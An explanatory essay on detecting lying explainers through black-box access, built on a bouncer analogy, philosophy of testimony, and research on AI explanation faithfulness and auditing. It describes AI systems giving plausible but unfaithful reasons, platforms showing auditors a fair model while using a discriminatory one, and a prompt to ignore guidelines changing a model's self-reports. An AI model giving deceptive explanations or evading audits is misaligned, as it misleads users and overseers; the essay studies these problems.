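# Can a lying explainer be detected by a user who cannot inspect it?

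## What is a stated reason, and when is it a lie?

A nightclub bouncer turns a guest away and tells him his shoes are wrong. The shoes are the bouncer's stated reason, the reason someone gives for a decision. But the manager has told the bouncer to let in nobody with dark skin, so the guest's skin colour is the operative reason, the one that produced the refusal. The guest wants to know whether to believe the bouncer, but he did not hear the manager's instruction and cannot see what the bouncer was thinking.

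Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan, computer scientists at the French National Center for Scientific Research, use this bouncer to represent online services that explain their own decisions, and they base a proof on the comparison. Kayser-Bril (2019), in *“Explainable AI” doesn’t work for online services*, reports their version, in which a bouncer with such orders can blame the wrong shoes or the wrong shirt and hide the real basis for his decision. One service they have in mind is Facebook, which has a "Why am I seeing this ad?" feature and picks its ads with an algorithm that draws on about 900 variables. Kayser-Bril adds that European data protection law now requires organisations to explain algorithmic decisions to the people they affect. Many people are therefore in roughly the same position as the guest. In this report, the explainer is the one who gives the reason, and the user is the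 one who receives it.

The user has what computer scientists call black-box access, meaning he can only submit cases and see the answers. The guest can change his shoes and queue again, or send a friend in the same shoes, and each attempt gets him one more decision and perhaps one more reason. He can check some of what he hears on the spot. "You can't come in because your shoes are white" claims both that the shoes are white and that their whiteness is why he was refused. He can check the first claim by looking at his shoes, but the second is about causes, and nearly all the difficulty is in checking it.

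It also matters which features the bouncer can admit to using. Shoes are a permitted feature, since a club can openly refuse people over them. Skin colour is a hidden feature, which means the bouncer uses it, or might use it, but would not say so. He would hide it because using it is illegal, but a lender might hide a legal feature to keep competitors from copying it.

### Producing a decision and justifying it

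When a guest asks a bouncer "Why can't I come in?", he may be asking what led the bouncer to refuse him or what entitles the bouncer to do so. A good answer to one question can be a false answer to the other.

Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the distinction with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but she acts because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she justifies the tax to parliament by citing child obesity, everything she says about obesity may be true, but parliament will still have a false account of why she introduced it.

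The same thing can happen at the door. Suppose the club has a posted ban on white shoes and the guest is wearing them. The rule then justifies the refusal. But if the bouncer decided when he saw the guest's face, and only then looked down for a reason to give, the rule is a false explanation of his decision. It is still false if he would have refused anyone in white shoes, had he noticed the shoes first. In that case he could truthfully say "you wouldn't have got in anyway", but not "I refused you because of your shoes".

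So having a reason is different from acting on it, a point that the philosopher Donald Davidson made central to the theory of action. Someone may know two good reasons for vacuuming early in the morning (there will be no time later, and it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour) and act on only one of them. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* presents his view, explaining an action by a reason is a kind of causal explanation, and only causation can pick out the real reason from the many available ones. The guest can therefore confirm that the shoe rule exists, is sensible and applies to him without learning anything about whether it was the real reason.

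Othello would say that he kills Desdemona because she has been unfaithful. She has been faithful, so his false belief explains the killing. For such cases, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a third kind of reason, the explanatory reason. The term "operative reason" has to cover these, and also features that the decider never considers as reasons. A bouncer may act on an unease about dark skin without ever considering it as a reason, and a statistical model has features that change its output without considering anything. A feature is operative if it produced the decision, as it did in both cases.

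### One sentence from four bouncers

"It's your shoes" can come from bouncers in quite different positions. The guest hears the same words each time.

| At the door | Did the shoes produce the refusal? | Does the bouncer think they did? | Name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The bouncer refuses the guest for his skin colour, knows it, and blames the shoes. | No | No | Lie |
| A bouncer who thinks of himself as fair feels uneasy about a dark-skinned guest, notices white shoes, and sincerely blames them. | No | Yes | Confabulation |
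| In bad light the bouncer takes cream leather shoes for white trainers and refuses the guest over them. | Yes, through a false belief about them | Yes | Honest mistake |
| The club refuses white shoes only on dark-skinned guests. The bouncer mentions the shoes and stops there. | In part | In part | Misleading omission |

Lying has no universally accepted definition, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional one with four conditions. The liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Under this definition, a lie can be true. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by inventing a hiding place for his comrade, who happens to be hiding exactly there. A bouncer could also tell a true lie. Suppose his manager, watching on a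 camera, radios down "not him". The bouncer assumes the reason is the guest's skin colour and, to cover for his boss, tells the guest it is his shoes. If the manager had in fact objected to the shoes, the bouncer has lied but given the guest the right explanation.

Philosophers dispute most of these conditions. Some add that the statement must be false. Others drop the intention to deceive, so that a frightened witness who gives false testimony without wanting anyone to believe it still lies. We can set aside the dispute over intent here, because a bouncer who says "shoes" with an open wink gives the guest nothing to detect. A more important dispute is over a speaker who has no idea whether a claim is true but asserts it flatly anyway. Some philosophers hold that he is lying too, but on the traditional definition he isn't, because he doesn't believe the claim is false. So an explainer who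 makes up a reason without caring to find out the real one is lying on the first view but merely reckless on the traditional one.

**Confabulation.** Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes confabulation as an ill-grounded explanation that people offer sincerely when they are unaware of what influenced their choice. If they know that the explanation is untrue or ill-grounded, they are lying instead. In an imaginary example suggested by experiments with real shoppers, Roberto chooses the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings because of its position, but does not know this and sincerely says that it was the brightest. On Bortolotti's definition, a confabulated reason can be true, since someone without the relevant evidence can be right by luck, but the false ones are what should worry a user. The essay *Confabulation* gives another example, in which hiring managers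 are unaware of their own biases and give perfectly respectable explanations for their choices.

Swati, another of the three shoppers, also chose by position, but she hears "why did you choose it?" as a request for a justification, so she names a feature that would make stockings worth choosing. A bouncer who answers "why?" by reciting the dress code may also be giving a justification rather than reporting on himself, though the guest will probably take his answer as a report.

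**Honest mistakes.** Sylvia, the remaining shopper, chose her pair because she thought it the brightest. She is wrong about the stockings, but she gives her real reason. The bouncer who misjudges cream leather makes the same kind of mistake. Of the four cases, his is the easiest for the guest to detect, because the guest can hold a shoe up to the light. Mistakes about the reason itself are harder to spot. Suppose a second bouncer asks his colleague why the guest is outside, hears "shoes", and passes it on. The explanation is false, but the second bouncer did not confabulate, because he had decent evidence for it, and he did not lie, because he believed it.

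**Omissions.** On the traditional definition, keeping silent is not lying, and neither is saying something true in order to mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex that week. She replies that her ex has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she was out with him the night before. The bouncer in the last row of the table also misleads by saying something true. His remark about the shoes is even useful, since the guest would get in wearing black ones. But he doesn't tell the guest that a white man would have got in wearing the shoes the guest has on. If the bouncer adds "nobody gets in wearing those", he is lying.

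### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation of a machine-learning model's decision faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the decision, and plausible if it convinces people. The bouncer's explanation is faithful if the stated reason is the one the bouncer acted on. It is plausible because people know that clubs have dress codes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses these terms and applies them to language models, whose explanations can be fluent, coherent and persuasive while missing the computations that influenced the answer.

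A correct explanation is not necessarily faithful either. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adopts a definition by the researcher Camburu that includes a warning against confusing the two. An argument for an answer can be sound regardless of how a model reached that answer. For example, a model can get a sum right by some shortcut and then print the textbook derivation. Like the dress-code rule, the derivation is a good justification that played no part in the decision.

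Plausible but unfaithful explanations are easy to produce. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which one component makes the decision and another, trained on human-written explanations, generates the text. Nothing in this design ties the text to the decision. They suggest that such an explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high, as when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) attributes the problem to incentives, since the person asking wants to understand how the decision was made, while a system built for plausibility is geared towards persuading them that it was right. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), the way developers train large language models also favours plausibility.

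If the guest judges an explanation by whether it sounds true, Jacovi and Goldberg think he is measuring only its plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also show that a useful explanation need not be accurate. In their example, a system answers trivia questions and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the answers with highlighted punctuation and would do better at the task, although every highlight was arbitrary. Their argument does not seem to rule out ignoring how convincing an explanation sounds and comparing it with other decisions, since someone who does this is no longer judging its quality.

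Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation loses information by simplifying, so it will diverge somewhere from the process it describes. They ask for degrees of faithfulness and a standard for when an explanation is faithful enough to use. This seems right, and it affects how omissions should count. No single sentence could report 900 variables, so a user can reasonably complain about an omission only if the missing information would have changed what he did next or whether he objected.

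### Who would be lying

Detecting a lying explainer involves three separate questions: whether the stated reason is false, whether the explainer knows that it is false, and whether a user with black-box access can show either. An explainer can give a false reason without knowing it, like the sincere bouncer with the uneasy feeling, or give a true reason that he believes is false, like the bouncer with the radio. Which questions a user needs to answer depends on what he wants. A guest who hopes to get in next Saturday only has to know whether new shoes would help, but to call the bouncer a liar he needs to know what the bouncer believed.

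Whether an explainer can be expected to know the real reason depends on whether it is a person, a firm that speaks for a model, or a model that speaks for itself. The bouncer with orders from his manager made the decision himself and can be expected to know why. A firm often doesn't know. Kayser-Bril points out that nobody at Facebook decides which advertisements a given user sees, because the algorithm found the relevant patterns on its own. Firms can use a second, simpler algorithm that approximates the first and produces a readable reason. In a 2025 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Nicholson Price endorses the view of Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen that such explanations are "insincere" because they give a reason that might explain the system's decision, with no guarantee that it is the actual one. The word suits the firm better than the algorithm, which can't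 be sincere in the first place. A firm that presents the approximation as *the* reason, knowing that it has not checked, is like the speaker who flatly asserts something he has no idea about.

A firm can also lie outright through a machine. The traditional definition of lying allows for lying to people through something that is not a person, as when a customer types false answers into a cash machine to deceive a bank. A firm that builds its system to print "insufficient income" whenever the real reason is the applicant's nationality is lying to the applicant, even if the system has no beliefs of its own.

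When a user asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, it is less clear that anyone is lying if the reason is false. Under the traditional definition, a liar believes the statement is false and intends the hearer to accept it, but the definition doesn't settle whether a language model has beliefs or intentions. The firm behind it may not have known that the chatbot would give this reason. The user can therefore receive a false reason that nobody believed to be false. He can still ask whether the stated reason is the one that produced the answer, but finding that it isn't would not be enough to show that anyone lied.

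## Why believe anyone about their own reasons?

If the bouncer tells the guest that the last bus leaves at one, the guest will probably believe him and get to the stop before then. He is relying on testimony, the philosophers' term for what someone says when another person takes it as a ground for belief. Hardly anyone thinks he should stop relying on it. Hume wrote that there is "no species of reasoning more common, more useful". Gelfert (2018) quotes this line in *Testimony* and notes that philosophers mostly argue about how and when we learn from others, and seldom about whether we do.

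Believing the bouncer about why he refused the guest takes more trust. Nobody else could see what he was thinking, and he may have a lot to lose by telling the truth.

### Checking the speaker

Reductionists think that testimony justifies a belief only through ordinary evidence, such as observation, memory and induction. In Hume's version, I infer by induction that what someone tells me is probably true, because what people have told me has usually turned out to be true. The standard objection is that nobody has enough evidence that testimony is usually true. We have checked very little of what we have been told, and we did much of that checking by asking other people.

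Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggests that children may have better evidence than this objection allows. A child hears about the furry cat or the toy under the piano, sees the object, and sees that the speaker is looking at it too, so she can learn early on that people tend to talk about things they know. Goldman doesn't press the suggestion, and it seems to fail when people talk about their reasons, because a child can see that her father is looking at the toy but can't see his motive for refusing to fetch it.

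The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker agrees that nobody can vindicate testimony wholesale. But Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, argues that a hearer doesn't need to. He needs grounds for trusting this speaker about this statement. At the club door, her argument would go like this:

1. The bouncer said that the shoes were his reason.
2. He was sincere.
3. He is competent on the matter, meaning that if he sincerely said it was the shoes, it would be the shoes.
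4. So the shoes were his reason.

The guest needs support for 2 and 3 that doesn't depend on already knowing 4. Fricker lets him start by assuming that a speaker is trustworthy, without investigating each time, provided he stays alert for signs to the contrary. She thinks the best way to judge a speaker's trustworthiness is to work out why he said what he did, using whatever the hearer knows about the speaker's character and circumstances.

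Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, accepts that hearers need such grounds but denies that monitoring speakers provides them. He reads the psychology of lie detection as showing that people who monitor a speaker form beliefs no more reliable than those of people who trust blindly. He qualifies this slightly, because research on how people uncover lies outside the laboratory is more encouraging.

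Fricker's standard is also harder to meet for stated reasons. It lets a hearer judge a speaker's track record by past statements the hearer has independently confirmed, but the guest may have confirmed dozens of the bouncer's statements about buses and none about his motives. Asking why he said "shoes" may not help either, because a bouncer who minded the shoes would say it, and so would one who wanted to avoid a discrimination complaint. Applied strictly, Fricker's standard will therefore often leave the guest with no right to believe the explanation. That seems correct for the bouncer but rather harsh for a friend who explains why she is late.

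### Trusting by default

Anti-reductionists would let the guest believe the friend straight away. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they hold that testimony is a source of warrant in itself. A hearer may accept what he is told until he has a reason to doubt it, called a defeater. Fricker finds an early form of the view in the Nyaya school of Indian philosophy. In eighteenth-century Scotland, Thomas Reid held that we have a natural tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe what we hear.

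C. A. J. Coady argues that most reports must be true because we understand one another. We learn what a community's words mean by matching its reports to the things they are about, and we could not do this if most of the reports were false. Tyler Burge, in "Content Preservation" (1993), argues that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that a rational source is, other things being equal, a source of truths. He concludes that we may accept what someone presents as true, without evidence about the speaker, unless we have stronger reasons not to.

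Fricker calls a default right of this kind "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Her main objection is that even if most assertions are true, plenty are false, particularly on some subjects, and we shouldn't infer that something is true merely because it belongs to a class with many false members. Burge's argument also has trouble with liars, since lying can be perfectly rational. He grants that lying can serve the liar's interests, but thinks it conflicts with reason's function of presenting the truth. Even if he is right, a listener can't learn from this how often people lie in a particular situation.

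Coady's argument is also much weaker for claims about people's own reasons. It works well for claims about cats and rain, which a learner can check by looking. But an outsider could still learn the language of a community that told the truth about cats and rain and routinely lied about why it turned people away from jobs and nightclubs.

A lot then depends on what counts as a defeater. Goldman imagines you sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. The guest is unlikely to find anything so decisive, and will usually know only that the bouncer has a motive to lie. If a motive is enough to defeat default trust, that trust rarely applies to reasons for refusing someone, because people who refuse others nearly always want to look fair. If it isn't enough, the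 guest may believe any liar with a respectable story. It seems better to count the motive as a defeater. Anti-reductionists who do so will ask the guest for roughly the evidence Fricker wants, and the two camps will mostly disagree about the friend.

### Answering for what one says

Both arguments so far concern how likely the bouncer's statement is to be true. Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, uses the name evidentialism for the idea that testimony provides a reason for belief by providing evidence. Richard Moran thinks this idea leaves out that when one person tells another something, the speaker gives his assurance that it is true and takes responsibility for its truth.

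Suppose the guest sees the bouncer glance at his face and frown, and concludes that his skin colour was the problem. If he is wrong, he can blame only himself, because the bouncer didn't offer the frown as a reason to believe anything. But he has a complaint against the bouncer if the bouncer tells him "it's your shoes" and that is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* discusses this right of complaint, which Moran and Benjamin McMyler use to argue that an assurance gives the hearer a different kind of reason than evidence does.

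The obvious objection is that liars give assurances too, and a right to complain doesn't make a statement more likely to be true. A defender can say that an assurance counts only when the speaker is reliable, but then the speaker's reliability seems to be the only reason to believe him. *The Epistemology of Testimonial Trust* responds by distinguishing reasons that make a belief reasonable from reasons that guide us to true beliefs. An assurance could give a reason of the first kind without making the belief probable. This may save the view as an account of trust between people, but a guest who wants to know why he is outside needs a reason that guides him to the truth.

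A right to complain is little use to people who can never find out that they were wronged. It is more useful when the explainer gives its reason in writing. If a lender rejects an applicant in writing for "insufficient income", and he later meets someone with a lower income who got a loan from the same lender, he has grounds to challenge the explanation.

### The only witness

Most of us defer to people about their own minds. If someone says she has a headache, we don't ask how she knows. Philosophers call this first-person authority. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) points out that nobody can trace such a report back through outside evidence, and that we accept it because we assume the speaker has privileged access to her own states.

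The bouncer has this kind of authority about some of what happened. If he says he thought the shoes were hideous, he is better placed than anyone to know. But if he says he refused you because of them, he is making a claim about what caused the refusal, and he may be confabulating. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that people can be confidently wrong about such causes.

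First-person authority doesn't make anyone honest either. The better the bouncer knows his real reason, the better he can steer the guest away from it. A firm that speaks for its model has no first-person authority about the model's decisions. It is more like an outside expert with a commercial interest in keeping its customers.

### What a novice can go on

Goldman's paper is about a novice who hears two experts disagree and can't judge the subject for himself. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to rate them (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The guest is a novice about the bouncer's reasons, though he usually has only one expert to hear from, the bouncer himself.

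Goldman separates esoteric statements, whose truth the novice can't assess, from exoteric ones, which he may be able to. The guest can see that the shoes are white, so that statement is exoteric, but the claim that they caused the refusal is esoteric. The novice can still judge esoteric claims indirectly. If one expert has an answer to every objection and the other never does, that is some sign that the first knows more. So the guest might point at a man inside in white trainers and see whether the bouncer has an answer. But a good answer may only show that the bouncer knows the dress code. Goldman adds that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide, because well-coached witnesses give them too, as would a bouncer who has used the same excuse for years.

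Agreement among other people adds little if they all rely on the same source. Goldman gives the examples of followers who believe whatever their guru believes, and people who repeat a rumour without having seen the facts. The bouncer's colleagues are also repeating a rumour if they only heard "shoes" from him. Credentials don't help much either, since a licence to work on the door may show that he completed his training but not why he refused this guest. An auditor who had looked inside a lender's model could say something more useful about its reasons, but the applicant would then need grounds for trusting the auditor's testimony.

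The bouncer's interests are most informative when he speaks against them. If he says "I don't let in people with your skin colour", he is risking his job, so the guest can be fairly sure that he means it. If he says "shoes", his interests make a lie more likely than it would be about the bus. But an honest bouncer would also rather avoid a discrimination complaint, so the guest can't tell from the motive whether this one is lying.

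To judge the bouncer's track record, the guest would need to know the real reasons for his past decisions, and he never finds out. But he can test what the explanation implies. If his white shoes were the only problem, he should get in next Saturday in black ones. A refusal would count against the explanation, assuming nothing else had changed. Getting in would support it, but not decisively, because the guest would also get in if the club refused white shoes only on dark-skinned guests.

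### When a machine explains itself

All of this assumes a speaker who can know things and mean what he says. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note that philosophers dispute whether AI systems have justified beliefs or communicative intentions. They set this dispute aside and propose basing trust on what people can verify, including whether a system has demonstrated competence. A reductionist could use this approach. The assurance view is harder to apply, since it is unclear how a chatbot could take responsibility for a false statement, though the firm that runs it might.

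Petruzella argues that users already treat chatbots as informants rather than as instruments like thermometers, a distinction that comes from Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker (not the Fricker of *Against Gullibility*). Users argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and rely on what they say. But when a chatbot says that it finds a problem interesting, the same users tend to dismiss the statement without considering it. They may say that the chatbot is only repeating patterns from its training text. Petruzella replies that it learned about the Battle of Hastings from training text too, and suspects that people withdraw their trust where continuing to trust would create moral obligations.

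The best reply to Petruzella's charge of inconsistency is that historians checked the evidence about Hastings before their work reached the training text. The text about inner life comes from people describing their own, which can teach a model the vocabulary without giving it any access to its own states. Petruzella answers that human reports of inner states have no outside chain of evidence behind them either, and that future research might find indirect ways to check a machine's. Petruzella also concedes that the difference may justify treating a model's statements about history and about its inner states somewhat differently. The charge is stronger against people who explain away a chatbot's "yes, I have feelings" as training but accept "no" at face value.

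Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, sets two conditions for treating a machine's report about itself as evidence for what it reports. The reference condition requires that the "I" in the report refer to the system that produced it. The causation condition requires that the reported state helped produce the report. A tape of someone saying "it's raining" fails the causation condition because it would play the same words in sunshine.

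Šekrst tested two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published versions saved at different points in training. A model first learns to predict a very large body of general text. Developers then train it on example dialogues and on answers that people or other systems have marked as better. Šekrst gave prompts about the models' inner lives to versions saved at 66 points in the first phase and to versions saved after the later stages.

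In the first phase, the "I" rarely referred to the model. Of 42,500 continuations from the main Pythia model, 62 contained a first-person claim to be an AI, and she read all 62 and found that they were accidental. The OLMo model made such claims more often, but 74 percent of them came when the prompt asked it to continue a story about a chatbot, and it had learned to write that character's lines.

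To find what caused the standard denial, Šekrst counted phrases in the training text. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) that Pythia learned from. It occurs about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for OLMo's general text, and about 2,664 times per billion in its example dialogues. OLMo learned the denial from the example dialogues. Šekrst had expected it to come from the general text, since chatbots were already common when people collected that text. The people who choose between a model's answers can't see its inner states, so if the denial were false, their choices wouldn't correct it.

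Prompting also easily changed the finished OLMo assistant's answers. It answered no in 23 of 25 attempts when asked whether it was conscious, but yes in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. When asked for a diary entry as itself, it nearly always described a human day, with birdsong or a jog in the park.

Šekrst concludes that the causation condition has not been met, which is a weaker claim than that it has failed. People also learn from others how to talk about feelings, but we have independent evidence that their reports vary with their states. Her models are also far smaller than commercial chatbots, so her results can't establish what a larger system's reports depend on.

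Šekrst and Petruzella agree that training taints denials as much as affirmations. But Petruzella would give both some initial weight and look for corroboration, and thinks a long, carefully hedged self-report from the chatbot Claude is hard to dismiss as just a product of training. Šekrst would not count such reports as evidence until someone shows that they depend on an independently identified inner state, and she thinks developers can train hedging too. Her position seems stronger here, because a model trained on a great deal of careful philosophy could produce careful hedges whether or not it had anything to report.

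Her experiments were about consciousness, but the two conditions also apply to reasons. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells an applicant "I declined your loan because of your income", when a separate scoring model made the decision. The "I" then refers to the wrong system. Even if one model makes the decision and explains it, the explanation is evidence only if the model would have given a different one had the real reason been different. The chatbot's accuracy about history doesn't justify assuming this, because its training text is full of people explaining their own decisions, and it could be imitating them.

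The same test works on a lying bouncer, who would say "shoes" whatever his reason was, and on a sincere one who always finds something wrong with the shoes of guests who make him uneasy. The guest can use it without first deciding which kind of bouncer he is dealing with. His task is also easier than finding out whether a chatbot is conscious, because a bouncer's reason for refusing people should affect who else gets refused.

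## Can a single explanation show that it is false?

On his first visit, the guest has not seen who else gets refused. He has only one decision and one reason for it, like most people turned down by a lender or a website. In *The Bouncer Problem* (2019, revised for a journal in 2020), Le Merrer and Trédan argue that this is never enough to expose a careful liar.

### What the guest can check

Le Merrer and Trédan split everything the bouncer might react to into permitted features, *p*, and hidden ones, *h*. The club's rule *R* takes both and returns a decision, "in" or "out". The rule is legitimate if changing the hidden features never changes the decision:

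*R*(*p*, *h*) = *R*(*p*, *h′*) for every *p* and for every *h* and *h′*

A rule against white shoes is legitimate if it applies to every guest, but not if it applies only to dark-skinned guests, because then the same man in the same shoes would get in if his skin were lighter.

They treat an explanation as a general claim that the decision follows wherever the reason holds. On this reading, "it's your shoes" means that the bouncer turns away anyone wearing those shoes. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, since the general claim could be true even if the bouncer had turned this guest away because of his face.

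But the guest can't check even the general claim. He can check only that the reason applies to him, that it is a reason for keeping him out, and that he was kept out. To know that the same reason would keep everyone else out, he would have to see what happens to them.

Le Merrer and Trédan deliberately make lying harder for their bouncer by requiring him to always give a reason that is true of the guest and consistent with the decision. If he can deceive people under these conditions, he can do it more easily when he is free to be vague or leave things out.

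### Why an innocent rule always fits

Suppose the bouncer refuses a guest because of his hidden features. A club with a different rule could refuse everyone whose permitted features exactly match his and admit everyone else. This rule doesn't use hidden features, so it is legitimate, and it also keeps this guest out. If the bouncer had let him in, we could use the reverse rule, which admits only people whose permitted features exactly match his.

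So whatever the decision, some legitimate rule would have produced it. An honest bouncer following that rule would have made the same decision and could have given a reason based on the rule. A lying bouncer can give the same reason. The guest would see and hear the same thing from either bouncer, so nothing he sees or hears can prove which one he is dealing with.

Exactly half of all legitimate rules fit any one decision. Each legitimate rule has an opposite, which admits everyone the rule refuses and refuses everyone it admits. The opposite also ignores hidden features, so it is legitimate too. Exactly one rule in each pair refuses this guest.

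For example, suppose the only permitted features are whether a guest's shoes are white and whether he wears a hat. That makes four kinds of guest. A legitimate rule assigns "in" or "out" to each kind, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 legitimate rules. Eight of them assign "out" to a hatless guest in white shoes.

The count shows that a liar has plenty of legitimate rules to choose from, since one picked at random would fit his decision half the time. This doesn't mean that the bouncer has a 50 percent chance of being honest, because the count doesn't measure how often bouncers lie. It also gives a sensible dress code the same weight as a rule against white shoes without a hat and hats without white shoes.

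In the preprint's abstract, Le Merrer and Trédan claim to "prove the impossibility" of reliable remote explanation from a single explanation. In the journal version they "observe" it, and they also change a heading to describe the result as an observation instead of an impossibility. Even in the preprint, they labeled the statement "Observation 1" and proved it in one line. The milder word seems right because the result follows so directly from the definitions, but the rewording doesn't make the result any less true.

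They also write that the result gives a formal proof of why nobody can trust Facebook's explanations of its ads. This claim is too strong if it means that the explanations are false, or that nobody could have other grounds for believing them. The argument shows only that a single explanation can't give users grounds for believing it, which is as much a problem for an honest company trying to clear its name.

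### Two disguised guests

In Le Merrer and Trédan's example, a club looks at whether people are in disguise, how old they are and whether their socks are pink. It admits disguised people under 60 and refuses older ones. Socks matter only for people without a disguise. The club doesn't want to reveal that it uses age, so age is the hidden feature.

Two guests arrive in disguise and white socks. One is 62 and the other is 49.

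| Guest | Decision | What the bouncer tells him | What an honest bouncer would tell him |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disguised, white socks, aged 62 | Refused | The club does not let in disguised people | The club does not let in disguised people of 60 or over |
| Disguised, white socks, aged 49 | Admitted | The club allows disguised people | The club allows disguised people under 60 |

The older guest knows that he is in disguise and that he was turned away, so his explanation passes both checks available to him. The younger guest's explanation passes the same checks, and he has little reason to question it because he was let in. The two stated rules contradict each other, but each guest has heard only one. If the guests compared their cases, they would have what Le Merrer and Trédan call an incoherent pair, two cases that are alike in every permitted feature but get different decisions.

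### When one explanation is enough

The innocent rule in the proof amounts to something like "because it is specifically you", which Le Merrer and Trédan concede might not count as an explanation under any accepted method. One might hope that liars would fail if they had to give simple reasons.

Requiring simple explanations would rule out the strange one, but the bouncer could still lie using any permitted feature the guest has. If the guest is wearing white shoes, the bouncer can say "We refuse everyone in white shoes". That rule is about as simple as a rule can be, and it ignores hidden features and keeps the guest out. The bouncer is in trouble only when he has no believable explanation to give. In the most extreme case that Le Merrer and Trédan consider, a club decides by gender alone and the bouncer has no permitted feature to blame, so he has to tell women "We never let anyone in"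 and men "We always let everyone in". A woman who can hear a crowd inside won't believe him.

The proof assumes that the user knows only the decision about her and the reason she was given, so it treats every legitimate rule as possible. But a guest often knows enough to rule some out. If the posters outside advertise a masked ball, the 62-year-old has good reason to doubt that the club refuses people in disguise. And if a club has published its full dress code and promised to refuse people for no other reason, a guest who meets every item knows that something is wrong as soon as the bouncer turns him away, whatever explanation he hears.

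Background knowledge can also count against an explanation without refuting it. The proof shows that an honest bouncer could have given the same reason, but not that he would have been as likely to give it as a lying one. If the guest knows that hardly any club in town objects to white shoes, he can reasonably become more suspicious when the bouncer blames his. He still can't prove that the bouncer is lying, because this may be one of the few clubs that do object.

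Researchers have applied the same idea to audits of automated systems. A platform under investigation can show the auditor a fair model while using a discriminatory one for its customers. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) point out that an auditor who relies only on the platform's answers can't detect this. They compare the answers with a second, independent source, which can be imperfect. In a test on census data, they guessed people's gender from their names with 94.2 percent accuracy. With 127 cross-checks in a budget of 750 queries, they caught the manipulation 70 percent of the time. This takes far more than one explanation, but it suggests that checking answers against even a rough outside source can expose the manipulation.

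The platform must not know what the auditor knows, though. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) stresses this in its analysis of how much unfairness a platform can conceal from an auditor who already holds a set of cases with known correct answers. Likewise, if the bouncer knows that the guest has seen the posters for the masked ball, he can blame the guest's socks instead.

**Reasons the user can see are false.** Le Merrer and Trédan's liar never says anything untrue about the guest, but real explainers often make false statements about the user. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) ran automated accounts on TikTok and compared the accounts' activity with the reasons TikTok gave for recommending videos to them. One account had never posted a comment, but the explanations for 34 percent of its recommended videos included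 "You commented on similar videos".

A user who has never commented can tell that explanation is false the first time he sees it. He still doesn't know why he got the video, or whether someone lied to him or TikTok was just careless with stock phrases. He can also catch only the most obvious kind of false reason this way. TikTok also gives generic explanations, such as "This video is popular in your country", which could be true but have played no part in the recommendation.

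Even when an explanation conflicts with the record, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract, telling her she was not creditworthy enough. It had relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. But the data the agency disclosed to her certified very good creditworthiness, according to *ECJ*, a report by the German news site heise online. One explanation and one set of records were enough for her to find a contradiction, but not to show that the operator lied. It may have received a poor score and believed it, in which case it gave her its real reason and the score was wrong.

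Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court ruled that people in her position are entitled to a description of the procedure and principles "actually applied", clear enough for them to understand which of their data went into the decision and how. It added that it could be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. That would help, because somebody could test a prediction such as "you would have got the contract with one fewer missed payment", though the customer can't do so with the letter alone. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg warn in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) that when a system is complex and uses many features, users may be unable to verify from one decision and its explanation that the explanation isn't made up. However, if a company claims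 that the information is a trade secret, the court's ruling requires it to hand the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

### How people judge explanations in practice

A user who could catch a false explanation may still miss it. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people a map with several routes between two points and each route's travel time. The participants picked a route, saw a recommendation from an AI agent, and picked again. The researchers had made up the agents, imagining that a shop owner might pay for a system that sends drivers past his door. The recommended route was typically longer, and there was no genuine reason for any of the recommendations.

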